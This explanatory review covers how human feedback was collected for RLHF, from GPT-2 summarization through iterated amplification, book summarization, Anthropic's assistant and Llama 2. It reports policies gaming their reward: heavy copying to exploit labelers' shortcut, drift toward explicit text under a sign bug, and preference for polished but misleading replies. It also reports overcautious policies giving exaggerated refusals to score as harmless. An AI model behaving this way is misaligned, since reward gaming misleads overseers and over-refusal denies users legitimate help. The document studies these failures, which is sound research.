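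| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then on labelers' choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on labelers' choices only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

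The copying was selective. When summarizing Reddit posts, the policy trained only on labelers' choices began with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hello" or "so". It may not have learned to skip these openings from the labelers, because the original GPT-2 skipped them too.

The models may have learned to copy because copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to mark down summaries that included anything not in the source, but no instructions about copying. When the original model copied a sentence, the result was usually true, so the labelers chose it and training made copying more common. The models that paraphrased made more mistakes, such as swapping names.

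This explanation doesn't account for how labelers judged human-written summaries. They preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A method that involves no learning, and just copies the first three sentences of the source, beat the human-written summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. It also beat the trained policy, on 55% and 60%. The OpenAI researchers disagreed with their labelers and reported that they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that many labelers, who wanted to work quickly, had checked whether a summary copied the source because that is much faster than checking whether it is a good summary.

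The agreement rates fit this account. On the Reddit task, two labelers picked the same summary 46% of the time, but a labeler and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. If the labelers had simply been less careful versions of the researchers, they should have agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other, as they did on positive continuations (44% with researchers and 38% with each other). The difference on Reddit suggests that the labelers shared a standard that the researchers didn't. The evidence is modest, as the researchers labeled only 100 questions per task and the 38% has a margin of 5 points. (In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% for positive continuations and 46% for Reddit as agreement between researchers and labelers, but in their appendix these are the rates between labelers.)

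The copying also affects how to interpret the 64%. The original model copied about 4% of its sentences on Reddit posts. If each summary were one sentence and the four options were independent, about 14% of the advance questions would contain exactly one copied summary, and fewer than 1% would contain two or more. The reward model could therefore learn from the advance batch that labelers like copying, but very little about which copied sentences they prefer. Once a policy copies most of the time, many questions contain several copied summaries, and a reward model can learn that preference from the answers. This would be a real advantage of continuous collection, though part of it would be in satisfying the labelers' shortcut.

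Labelers using the shortcut would also have preferred the continuously trained policy if it copied more than the advance-batch policy. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that the advance-batch policy often wrote inaccurate summaries, which would be consistent with less copying. They didn't include that policy when they counted accurate summaries, so the size of the difference in accuracy is unknown.

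### Testing with the labelers who trained the policy

During continuous training, the researchers tracked progress with questions that mixed two outputs from the original GPT-2 with two from the current policy. The labeler's choice counted as a win for whichever model had produced it, so a policy only as good as GPT-2 would win half the time. The researchers then added these answers to the reward model's training data.

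This reuse doesn't invalidate the measurement, because each answer first tested a policy that had not trained on it. Reuse also saved money, and the mixed questions were useful for training because they put old and new outputs side by side. But reuse left no human judgments from the run outside the training data, and nothing protected the progress estimate from a preference that the labelers shared. If they liked copying, they would have chosen the policy over GPT-2 more often as it copied more. Those choices would have raised the estimate, and the reward model would have trained on them too.

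The final comparisons used new inputs and new judgments of the policies' latest outputs, a kind of test that can reveal over-optimization. They did not reveal the problem because the labelers came from the same pool at Scale AI and followed the same instructions as in training. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous". Such a test shows that the policy has learned to satisfy the labelers, but the labelers' choices may not reflect what the researchers wanted, and training gives the policy an incentive to exploit any quirks in the labeling. The researchers exposed the problem without relying on the labelers, by counting copied sentences and reading the summaries themselves.

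### Three costs of continuous collection

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that continuous collection had been necessary for their best summaries, but for three reasons they planned to stop using it.

The first problem was the software, because gathering labels, training the reward model and training the policy had to run together as one distributed system. This slowed development, and a bug in one part could break the whole run.

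Debugging the machine learning was also difficult, because the researchers couldn't easily change one component while keeping the others constant. They often had to switch to a fixed dataset to find a fault, for example by training a reward model on its own, and then switch back.

Quality control was the third problem with continuous collection, and the one the researchers thought had limited their results most. Scale AI had to judge its labelers during training, so the reward model might have trained on some of a poor labeler's work before Scale AI identified that person. Quality was also hard to maintain over a long run, and the researchers often discovered a decline only after the run had ended, sometimes well after. They say this is why they failed to notice and penalize the labelers' preference for copying.

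Changes in the policy also weakened the checks on labelers. Scale AI tested its freelance labelers by mixing in questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, using outputs from the original GPT-2. Labelers couldn't tell these from real questions at the start of training, but the difference became noticeable as the policy changed. A labeler could then in principle be careful only on the test questions. Even an honest labeler's results on them would be little evidence of how that person judged the new summaries, which copied heavily from the source text.

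People's standards can also shift during training. In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated each output from 1 to 10, and the ratings drifted as labelers got used to the changing policy's outputs, so a 7 late in training didn't mean the same as a 7 at the start. Choosing the best of four avoids this problem because it requires no absolute standard.

Having people look at new outputs doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop a bad run. In one case, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty, so the policy trained toward whatever labelers liked least while still writing natural text. The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as very bad, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggest giving every labeler a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers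 can pull to stop the production line.

### The argument for batches

Ziegler and colleagues propose collecting labels in batches as a middle ground. In each round, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Labelers could take much longer over each batch, leaving time to find and remove bad labels before the reward model trains on them. Developers could fix or improve one component without changing the others. They could also select the most informative questions for the next batch, using existing methods for choosing many questions at once. Because human judgments are expensive, the dataset would stay small, and retraining the reward model on all of it each round would take little compute.

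This argument rests on practical drawbacks, and the paper contains no experiment with batches. As evidence that batching doesn't hurt learning, Ziegler and colleagues cite *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016). Li and colleagues, at Facebook, trained a question-answering program on feedback from a simulated teacher and then from people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They faced a similar practical problem, since updating the program after every answer would have meant keeping many copies synchronized while each talked to a different person. So they had the program answer a large batch of questions before each update, and they found that batch size made little difference.

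Their setting was much simpler than summarization. The program chose one answer from a list, and the numerical feedback was either 1 or 0. It learned directly from the teacher's feedback, so there was no reward model for the policy to exploit between batches. In the procedure Ziegler and colleagues propose, the policy can over-optimize a frozen reward model for a whole round before anyone judges its new outputs. Using fewer, larger rounds makes quality control easier but leaves such errors uncorrected for longer.

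### Closer work with labelers in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first project, put the plan into practice a year later. Besides collecting comparisons in batches, they changed how they worked with labelers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labelers in the earlier project often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average. This time the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush. The researchers trained the contractors before they started, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held individual video calls with them. The researchers also spent much more time reading summaries and working out what they meant by a good one, and throughout the project they monitored how well their judgments agreed with the labelers'.

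Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures can't be set directly beside the 38% from the first project, because labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four, and guessing alone would give 50% agreement instead of 25%. A rough correction is to subtract the agreement expected from guessing and divide by the most that could remain:

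(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

This correction gives an agreement of 0.17 between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries in the first project and 0.54 in the second. Agreement between pairs of researchers is 0.48 and 0.46. The task was therefore probably about as ambiguous as before, and most of the improvement came from labelers applying the researchers' standard. The correction is only approximate because the two projects used different summaries.

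Batching made some of this possible because it gave the researchers time to look at labels before using them. But they also changed the labelers' pay and training, the form of the question and the size of the models, and their policies began from a model already trained on human-written summaries. They ran no continuous or single-batch version for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the schedule. The results do show that batched collection can work well, and developers of later chat assistants also used it.

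Better agreement also didn't remove the labelers' preference for longer summaries. OpenAI reports that the policies adapted to this preference until their summaries reached the maximum length allowed.

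## Iterated amplification: people working with the model they are training

In the experiments on games and short summaries, a labeler could judge an output by looking at it, but some tasks are too large for that. Nobody can check every route and cost when comparing two designs for a city's transit system, and waiting to see how the chosen design performs could take ten years. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which people do such tasks with help from the model they are training. People work partly from the model's answers, so the data they produce depend on the model more than when they only compare finished outputs.

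### Splitting a question and combining the answers

A person receives a question, Q. They ask the current model a simpler question, Q₁, read its answer, A₁, and then ask another. After k subquestions they write a final answer, A. The system records the whole exchange:

(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

The model then trains on the question and the final answer, so it learns to answer in one step a question that took the person several. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the method as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. As the model improves, the person has better help and gives better answers, which the model then learns to imitate. There is no separate reward function, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how people split questions and combine the parts.

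One of the paper's tasks is small enough to do by hand. A list sends each of eight numbers to another:

1→4, 4→2, 2→7, 7→5, 5→3, 3→8, 8→6, 6→1

Each question asks where a given number of steps leads. The person can look up single steps and knows how to split a question about 2k steps into two questions about k steps, with the second starting where the first ends. An odd number of steps takes one extra lookup.

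In round one, the person is asked where two steps from 1 lead. The untrained model answers at random, but the person can answer without it by looking up 1→4 and 4→2, which gives 2. After training on many questions like this, the model can answer two-step questions directly.

In round two, the person has to work out where four steps from 1 lead. They ask the model where two steps from 1 lead, and it answers 2. They then ask where two steps from 2 lead, and it answers 5. The person gives 5 as the final answer, and the model trains on it. Once the model can answer four-step questions directly, the person can use it to answer eight-step questions.

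The paper's questions go up to 63 steps, which takes five levels of doubling. Without training between levels, splitting a 63-step question all the way down would take 63 lookups. A model that can already answer 31-step questions reduces this to two subquestions and one lookup.

Mistakes also pass from one level to the next. If the model had answered the second subquestion in round two with 7, the person would have reported 7 and the model would have trained on a wrong answer. If the model adds 1% of new mistakes at each level and a wrong part always makes the whole answer wrong, its accuracy falls from 99% on the first level to 73% on the fifth. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder effect, with slightly lower accuracy at each level than at the one below. Their system keeps replacing old training answers with new ones from the latest model, so an improvement at a low level gradually reaches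 the higher ones.

### What people can supply in advance

In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) say that the initial training set must contain solutions to the easiest problems and demonstrations of splitting harder problems into slightly easier ones and combining the results. For multiplication, a solution might be 5 × 6 = 30, and a demonstration might be 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. People could write all of this before training, because how to split a multiplication doesn't depend on the model's answers.

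In many problems, later subquestions depend on earlier answers. Evans and colleagues give an example from school algebra, where g(y) = y − 2, f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, and the task is to find the derivative of f at x = 1. A person could first ask for f as a polynomial (3x³ + x² − 2x), then for the derivative of that polynomial (9x² + 2x − 2), and then for the derivative's value at 1, which is 9. Each subquestion after the first contains the previous answer. Someone preparing demonstrations in advance could fill in the correct answer each time.

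But a half-trained model might return 3x³ + x² − 2 for the first part. A person who passes this on will end up with 11. A more careful person will notice that every term should contain an x, and ask again. The prepared demonstrations contain no such mistake, so they show neither reaction, just as the expert's laps in the DAgger racing experiment contained no recoveries.

| Human data | Can people supply it before training? |
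|---|---|
| The original questions | Yes |
| Answers to the easiest questions | Yes |
| The first subquestion for each question | Yes |
| Later subquestions | Only if they don't depend on earlier answers, or if people assume those answers are correct |
| Reactions to the model's wrong, vague or contradictory answers | No |
| Final answers based on the model's actual answers | No |

### A second model that predicts the person

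The model needs far more training answers than people could produce this way. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, the human predictor, to do the person's part. It learns to predict the next subquestion and the final answer. Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person answers some of the questions with the model's help, and the system records every decision.
2. The human predictor trains on these records.
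3. The human predictor takes the person's place and, with the current model answering its subquestions, produces many more answers.
4. The model trains on the answers from step 3.

The human predictor has much the same role as a reward model in RLHF, since it learns from a limited amount of human data and then stands in for people many times over. It is also vulnerable to distribution shift, because it has to react to the model's answers, which change throughout training. Early on, most answers are useless, so the records show a person ignoring them or giving up. A predictor trained only on those records might keep ignoring the model after its answers became good. It would also have no examples of how a person handles the rarer and more plausible mistakes of a better model.

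For this reason, Christiano and colleagues say that the human predictor needs continual updating. They base this on the method's design. Their experiments compare the complete method with ordinary supervised learning, so they don't show how much worse a frozen predictor would do. The researchers also slowed the change that the predictor faces by using a running average of the model's recent parameters, instead of the latest ones, to answer subquestions. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

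People don't have to take part in every exchange. Hubinger suggests that the model could take the person's place a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident. If people step in only when the model is unsure, they will rarely see its confident mistakes, which a random sample of exchanges would include.

### Five tasks, with a program in the person's place

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. They wrote a program to split each question into subquestions and combine the answers, and they counted how often the system called it.

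| Task | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|
| Follow a list of steps up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a connected group of points | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest path between two points | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on correct answers, which took tens of millions of labeled examples. The paper's text puts the number of decompositions for iterated amplification in the tens of thousands, although three of the five tasks needed 10,000 or fewer. Even the shortest-path task needed fewer than 25,000 calls, less than 1/400 of 10 million. Models trained with iterated amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as those trained on correct answers. The method reduced only the amount of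 outside help. It took slightly more training steps and about twice the computing per question, because the system had to generate the answers itself.

The test used new problems with known correct answers, so mistakes the model had learned from its own earlier answers would have lowered its score. Such a test is possible only because these tasks, unlike those the method is intended for, have an algorithmic solution.

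Using a program that split every problem by the same rule also removed most of the difficulties people would bring, such as inconsistency, misread answers and fatigue. The results therefore don't show whether people can split real problems usefully, or whether a model could learn their less orderly ways of splitting them. Evans and colleagues doubt that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful splits, and expect experts to need training. They proposed a project on school mathematics to investigate this but had not carried it out.

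Choosing the training questions was also easier than it would be with people. The model has to practice on the subquestions as well as the original questions, so the researchers chose training questions that made every possible subquestion reasonably likely to appear among them. A person might ask a subquestion that nobody had anticipated and the model had never practiced on. The model's answer would then be another for which the human predictor had no example of a person's reaction.

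### People splitting problems among themselves

Ought, a research organization, tested whether people could solve problems by splitting them into separate pieces. People filled every role, including the model's, so the experiments tested the splitting but not the effect of a changing model.

Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In most sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant saw one small part of a question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

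Ought also ran a relay, in which each participant worked on a programming puzzle for 10 minutes and then left notes for the next person. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, and they solved 4 of the puzzles. This is weak evidence against splitting up the work, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and some left bugs for the people after them. Ought called both sets of experiments exploratory and judged the approach neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

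The extra time matters less for training than it would for everyday work, because the trained model answers in one step, but it makes each piece of human data more expensive. The SAT sessions also suggest why a developer might have people do only part of the job. Ought responded to the delays by adding participants who could see the full text and answer the less interesting subquestions directly, so the others split only the most informative ones.

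### Summarizing books from the bottom up

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues applied a related method to a realistic task with paid labelers. They trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to summarize whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. A labeler took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The researchers estimate that this is more than 50 times as long as a single task in their method.

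A fixed program splits the work, so neither the labelers nor the model has to decide how to divide it. The program cuts a book into about 200 passages, and the model summarizes each one. The model then combines each group of 10 to 13 summaries into a summary of a section, and keeps combining until it has one summary of the whole book. The same model works at every level. Because a passage from the middle of a book can be hard to follow on its own, the model also sees its own summaries of what came before.

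Labelers first wrote example summaries to train the model. Then, in many batches, they compared summaries from the current best model. The training procedure was much the same as in the 2020 Reddit project. For any task above the lowest level, the labeler's source text was a set of model-written summaries.

Training moved up the book's structure in three stages:

| Stage | What labelers worked on | What they had as the source |
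|---|---|---|
| First passages | Summaries of the opening passages | The book's own text |
| First section | The same, plus one summary that combined them | The book's own text, or the model's passage summaries |
| Whole book | Summaries at every level | The book's own text at the bottom, and the model's summaries above it |

The researchers started with the lowest-level summaries because people would have wasted time trying to combine incoherent ones. They moved up a level whenever the model seemed good enough, without a fixed rule.

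### Inputs that change with the model

Wu and colleagues call the resulting problem auto-induced distributional shift, a shift that the model causes in its own inputs. Suppose labelers compare section summaries based on passage summaries from model A, and training on these comparisons produces model B. When model B summarizes a book, it writes its own passage summaries and combines them, but it was trained only to combine model A's. Training on new comparisons that use model B's passage summaries produces model C, which then has to combine its own summaries after being trained on model B's.

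In the summarization experiments with short posts, changing the policy made the labelers' comparisons less representative of its outputs, but the posts stayed the same. Here the source texts change too. The problem is worst near the top, where the input has passed through the model several times, and late in a book, where the model relies on more of its own earlier summaries.

Wu and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect, but they found that further training on passages generally led to better-rated section summaries. For section summaries, the benefit of better inputs therefore seems to have outweighed the harm from unfamiliar ones.

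Collecting data on higher-level tasks, where the model summarizes earlier summaries, did not clearly help. Models trained only on the first section of each book summarized whole books about as well as models trained at every level, and the last 175-billion-parameter model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suggest several possible reasons. They had done little tuning of the largest models because of the cost. Comparisons at higher levels were also noisier, because labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Finally, summarizing passages of the book made up only about a third of the training tasks at this stage, although it is the vast majority of the work in summarizing a whole book. None of these reasons fully explains why more data made the model worse, and the researchers could not rule out a bug or chance.

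The success of the first-section models is some evidence that people don't need to supply judgments at every level. But the data for the first section also came from repeated rounds, so this success isn't evidence that a single batch collected in advance would have been enough. Wu and colleagues did not test a whole-book version whose comparisons all came from such a batch. They suggest continuously updating the reward model, as in the GPT-2 project, as one change that might improve results.

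A smaller experiment on opening passages compared two ways of using labelers' time. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model either on example summaries alone or on examples followed by a single batch of comparisons of its own outputs. With 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons, the model did about as well as with 10,000 examples. With 10,000 of each, it did clearly better than with 20,000 examples. Each comparison also took 1.8 minutes, while each example took 6.5, because labelers compared three summaries after reading a passage once.

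Once the model wrote reasonably well, buying comparisons was therefore better than buying more examples. Unlike examples, comparisons provide new judgments of the model's own outputs. They also differ from examples in form and in how the model trains on them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging recent outputs.

### Readers who knew the whole book

To test complete summaries, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to the book site Goodreads. These were too recent to have been in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and the models' summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on the relative quality of model-written summaries.

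On average, the models' summaries were much worse than the human ones. Readers gave a 6 to just over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model and a 5 to over 15%, scores they also gave to some human-written summaries. Each model wrote three summaries per book, so 5% is about six of 120. According to the paper's abstract, the model matched human quality for about 5% of books, but the results section gives the figure as a share of summaries. The researchers say many summaries read more like a list of events than a coherent account.

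The ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the separate steps. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had tested only the steps, because labelers judged each summary against the text the model had received, and a summary can match that text perfectly even when the text is wrong.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance, but the passage alone doesn't make this clear. The model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler who sees only the passage summaries has no reason to doubt this. If one section summary includes the proposal and another leaves it out, the labeler should prefer the one that includes it, since a proposal would be an important event. The reward model is then trained to prefer the inaccurate summary, even though the labeler followed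 the instructions.

Even a low error rate would affect most books. If 2% of passage summaries contained a serious misreading, a book with 200 passages would have four on average. A labeler checking passages would approve 98% of them, and a labeler working at a higher level could not find the other 2% unless two summaries contradicted each other. Omissions are at least as hard to find. A clue in a mystery novel may look unimportant until the last chapter, and by then the model will have left it out of the earlier summaries. Resentment between two characters may build slowly through details that are each too small for any passage summary.

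Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers check the original text when a summary seemed confusing. They used the simpler version partly because their models could read only a short text at once. Checking the original would also have made the labelers' task harder and the software more complicated, and it would have helped only when labelers suspected a problem.

Testing the final summary therefore requires people who have read the whole source. At 12 hours per book, having two people read each of 40 books would have taken about 960 hours. Researchers could do this once or twice in a project, but not after every round of training.

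Some cheaper tests rely on summaries written by people who already knew the books. NarrativeQA is a set of questions and answers about books and films, based on plot summaries from Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues gave their model's summaries to a separate question-answering model and measured how well it answered the questions without the full text. The results were competitive with some earlier systems but well below the best one. They also compared their summaries with human-written ones from the BookSum dataset. On both tests, the model trained only on the first section scored slightly higher on most measures than the one trained at every level, which agrees with the readers' finding that the additional training hadn't helped. However, both tests cover well-known books, and the researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had seen the BookSum books in its original training.

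### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Ought (2020) measured how much judges miss when they see only part of the material. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a short argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to expose the argument's weaknesses. Participants who hadn't read the review each judged one step of the argument, and the claim passed only if every step did. The experts who had read the whole review provided the correct answers.

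The experiment covered 49 claims, of which 24 were true, and collected 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the longer arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, and other rules did much worse. One reasonable alternative was 59% accurate, while rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

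The mistakes were similar to those a labeler could make with a book. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one set of rules. In eight of them, judges had missed that part of the claim had no support. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, and judges accepted the argument. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

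The second expert had read the review and knew the claim was false, but could respond only with quotations. No quotation could directly show that the evidence was missing. Ought suggested letting these experts write objections in their own words, but had not yet tested it. The book labelers had less protection than Ought's judges, because nobody who had read the book was there to object.

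## A chat assistant retrained in rounds on new human comparisons

Unlike summaries, many replies from a general chat assistant have no source text for labelers to check them against. The labelers also choose what to ask the assistant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trained such an assistant on several rounds of comparisons. They also tested whether data from later rounds was more useful than the same amount from the first.

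### Conversations that the labelers steer

Labelers chatted with the model about any text-only task. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Labelers also rated the strength of each preference, and the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest rating.

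People respond to what the assistant has just written, so a new policy changes the inputs as well as the outputs. The book-summarizing model similarly affected the texts it was given to summarize.

Anthropic chose its labelers by how well they wrote, guessing that people who held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. It didn't filter them by agreement, and researchers and labelers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. OpenAI had reached 77% on summaries, where labelers also chose between two options.

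The comparisons came in three stages, nearly all from models with 52 billion parameters:

| Stage | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several replies (usually 16) from the starting model, according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

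Anthropic had trained the starting model to behave as if every conversation began with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the harmlessness comparisons, labelers tried to provoke bad replies.

### A new policy every week

Bai and colleagues began the weekly rounds because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. To show this, they split the first two stages of data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave clearly higher scores. This check needs no new human judgments, but it can miss over-optimization, since two reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

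The researchers thought the cause was a shortage of comparisons between good replies, and they used the policy itself to supply them:

1. They trained the best policy they could and had labelers chat with it.
2. They mixed the new comparisons with all the earlier ones.
3. They trained new reward models on the mixture, and then new policies against those reward models.
4. They repeated the cycle with the new policies.

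Bai and colleagues call this "iterated online" training but note that their use of "online" is unusual. The word normally means that one model keeps learning, whereas they retrained both models from the start in every round and carried over only the data from week to week. They collected the comparisons in batches, averaging about 4,400 a week.

Labelers clearly preferred the final policies to ones trained on the first two stages alone. But the final policies also had about 20% more data, a reward model that could process longer conversations, and better training settings. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

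### An experiment with equal amounts of data

The researchers therefore trained two more policies, for helpfulness only, with the same training settings. One used the roughly 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used the same number in total, with about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Labelers compared snapshots of both policies from different points in training and clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

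This rules out the amount of data and the settings as explanations. Replacing two thirds of the base comparisons with later ones produced a better assistant, so the later comparisons were more useful on average. The tower-building experiment lacked this control.

The two datasets still differed in where their replies came from. The base replies all came from one model, while the mixture's came from the starting model, the same model with a reward model choosing among its replies, and a series of trained policies. The mixture may have helped because its replies were better, because they were more varied, or because some of them came from policies like the one in training. Half of the later comparisons came from rejection sampling, which needs only one earlier reward model and no weekly retraining. A third policy, trained on 22,000 base and 22,000 rejection-sampling comparisons, would have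 shown whether the weekly rounds added anything.

The prompts also differed, since each policy trained mainly on the conversations in its own dataset, plus extra prompts written by a language model. Bai and colleagues say the group of labelers also changed during the project and probably improved. If so, the later comparisons may have been better regardless of which model wrote the replies.

Each dataset also had only one training run. The GPT-2 results suggest that two runs can differ a good deal by chance, and comparing many snapshots of the same run doesn't measure that variation. The experiment is good evidence for collecting comparisons of better replies, but weaker evidence that those replies have to come from the developer's own latest policy.

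### Lower accuracy on better replies

The final reward model, trained on data from all three stages, matched labelers' choices on 74% of the held-out base comparisons, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the online stage. All three figures come from the same reward model tested on different comparisons, so the decline does not mean that the model got worse from one stage to the next.

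When both replies are good, the difference in quality between them is usually smaller and labelers' choices are less predictable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale of 1, a reward model that scored every reply at its true quality would match labelers 74% of the time on pairs with a quality gap of 1.05, and 67% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.71.

Harder pairs may explain only part of the drop. Bai and colleagues point out that their data contain fewer excellent replies to learn from, and that telling them apart may take more skill. The online stage supplied only 19% of the helpfulness comparisons.

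A developer can check whether a new round has improved the reward model by testing the old and new versions on the same split. Suppose the old version scores 62% on the newest pairs and the new version scores 67%. The new version is better on those pairs, even if the old version scored 74% on the oldest ones.

A reward model's accuracy can vary between batches of labels even without a planned change of model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a study of training on the TL;DR summarization task, tested one reward model on different batches. It scored 50.8% on one batch, about the same as guessing, and 77.1% on another.

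### Predicted and actual approval

As training went on, the reward model predicted much larger gains in labelers' approval than their choices showed, even with new rounds of comparisons. Bai and colleagues compared the two using Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. A difference of 1 in the reward model's score corresponds to 174 Elo points.

Much of this gap came from the test conversations. The prediction was based on single replies that the policy wrote at the end of existing conversations, while labelers tested it in whole conversations where the models under comparison had written all the earlier replies. When the researchers scored those conversations with the reward model, its predictions came much closer to labelers' choices. Apparent over-optimization can therefore be partly due to a difference between two sets of test data.

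Adding up score differences may also exaggerate the gains. If a policy scores 2 points above an earlier one, which scores 2 points above the starting model, the formula predicts that the later policy will beat the earlier one 88% of the time, that the earlier one will beat the starting model 88% of the time, and that the later policy will beat the starting model 98% of the time. Even if both 88% predictions are right, people's preferences may not add up this way.

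In a more independent test, Anthropic hired professional writers, who were not among its labelers, to write both sides of ideal conversations with an assistant. Labelers then compared the writers' final replies with the models' replies to the same prompts. They preferred the replies from the model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness over the writers' replies 56% of the time, and those from the model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. The helpfulness-only model had done better than the other in ordinary conversations judged on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues think the order changed because the writers' prompts differed from labelers' usual ones. They also considered many of these prompts too easy and warn against concluding that the models were as useful as a skilled human assistant.

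Human-written text also exposed a fault in an earlier reward model, trained on data from the first two stages. The model chose correctly on 86% of a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but in three of them it confidently chose a polished reply containing misleading information over an honest one that admitted ignorance. It had trained only on model-written replies, and more rounds of these might not have included such a case.

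### Keeping the replies varied

As reinforcement learning continues, a policy's replies become less varied, which makes comparisons of them less useful. If a policy gives one particular answer 90% of the time, at least 81% of pairs will be identical, and a labeler's choice between identical replies provides no useful information for training the reward model. Labelers will also rarely see the alternatives that the policy has mostly stopped producing, even if some are better.

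As a partial remedy, Anthropic deployed several policies at once, including snapshots from different points in training and from different rounds. A labeler might then see replies from two policies with different habits, and the researchers could also use the labeler's choices to measure whether the newer policy was better. But some of the labeling time goes to older policies, so fewer comparisons involve the latest one. Bai and colleagues did not test how much variety this preserved.

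### Few examples of a good refusal

The harmlessness comparisons had a different gap. Labelers tried to make the assistant say something harmful, and at each turn they chose the more harmful reply. The conversation always continued from that reply, so it could get steadily worse. Anthropic wanted to explore how badly its models could behave.

For training, the other reply in each pair counted as the better one, but it was often only less bad. After the first turn, the assistant was also continuing a conversation built from its own worse replies. The data therefore trained the reward model on what to avoid, but included very few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues would have liked the assistant to practice what they call "hostage negotiation", explaining why a request was harmful or even trying to talk the person out of it.

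A policy could get a high harmlessness score simply by refusing, which is much easier to learn than being helpful. In an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising anyone who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it.

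Repeating the procedure with a newer policy would not have solved this, because the instructions determined which replies the conversations moved toward. The weekly rounds collected no harmlessness data anyway. The researchers partly corrected the balance by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They planned to ask labelers to choose the best reply instead, though in early trials some labelers got confused when they had to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply.

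### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

For the chat assistant described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected far more comparisons, about 1.4 million for helpfulness and safety over 14 weekly batches. Labelers wrote a prompt, saw replies from two different versions of the model, and chose one. Meta also varied the randomness with which the models chose their words, for the same reason that Anthropic deployed several snapshots.

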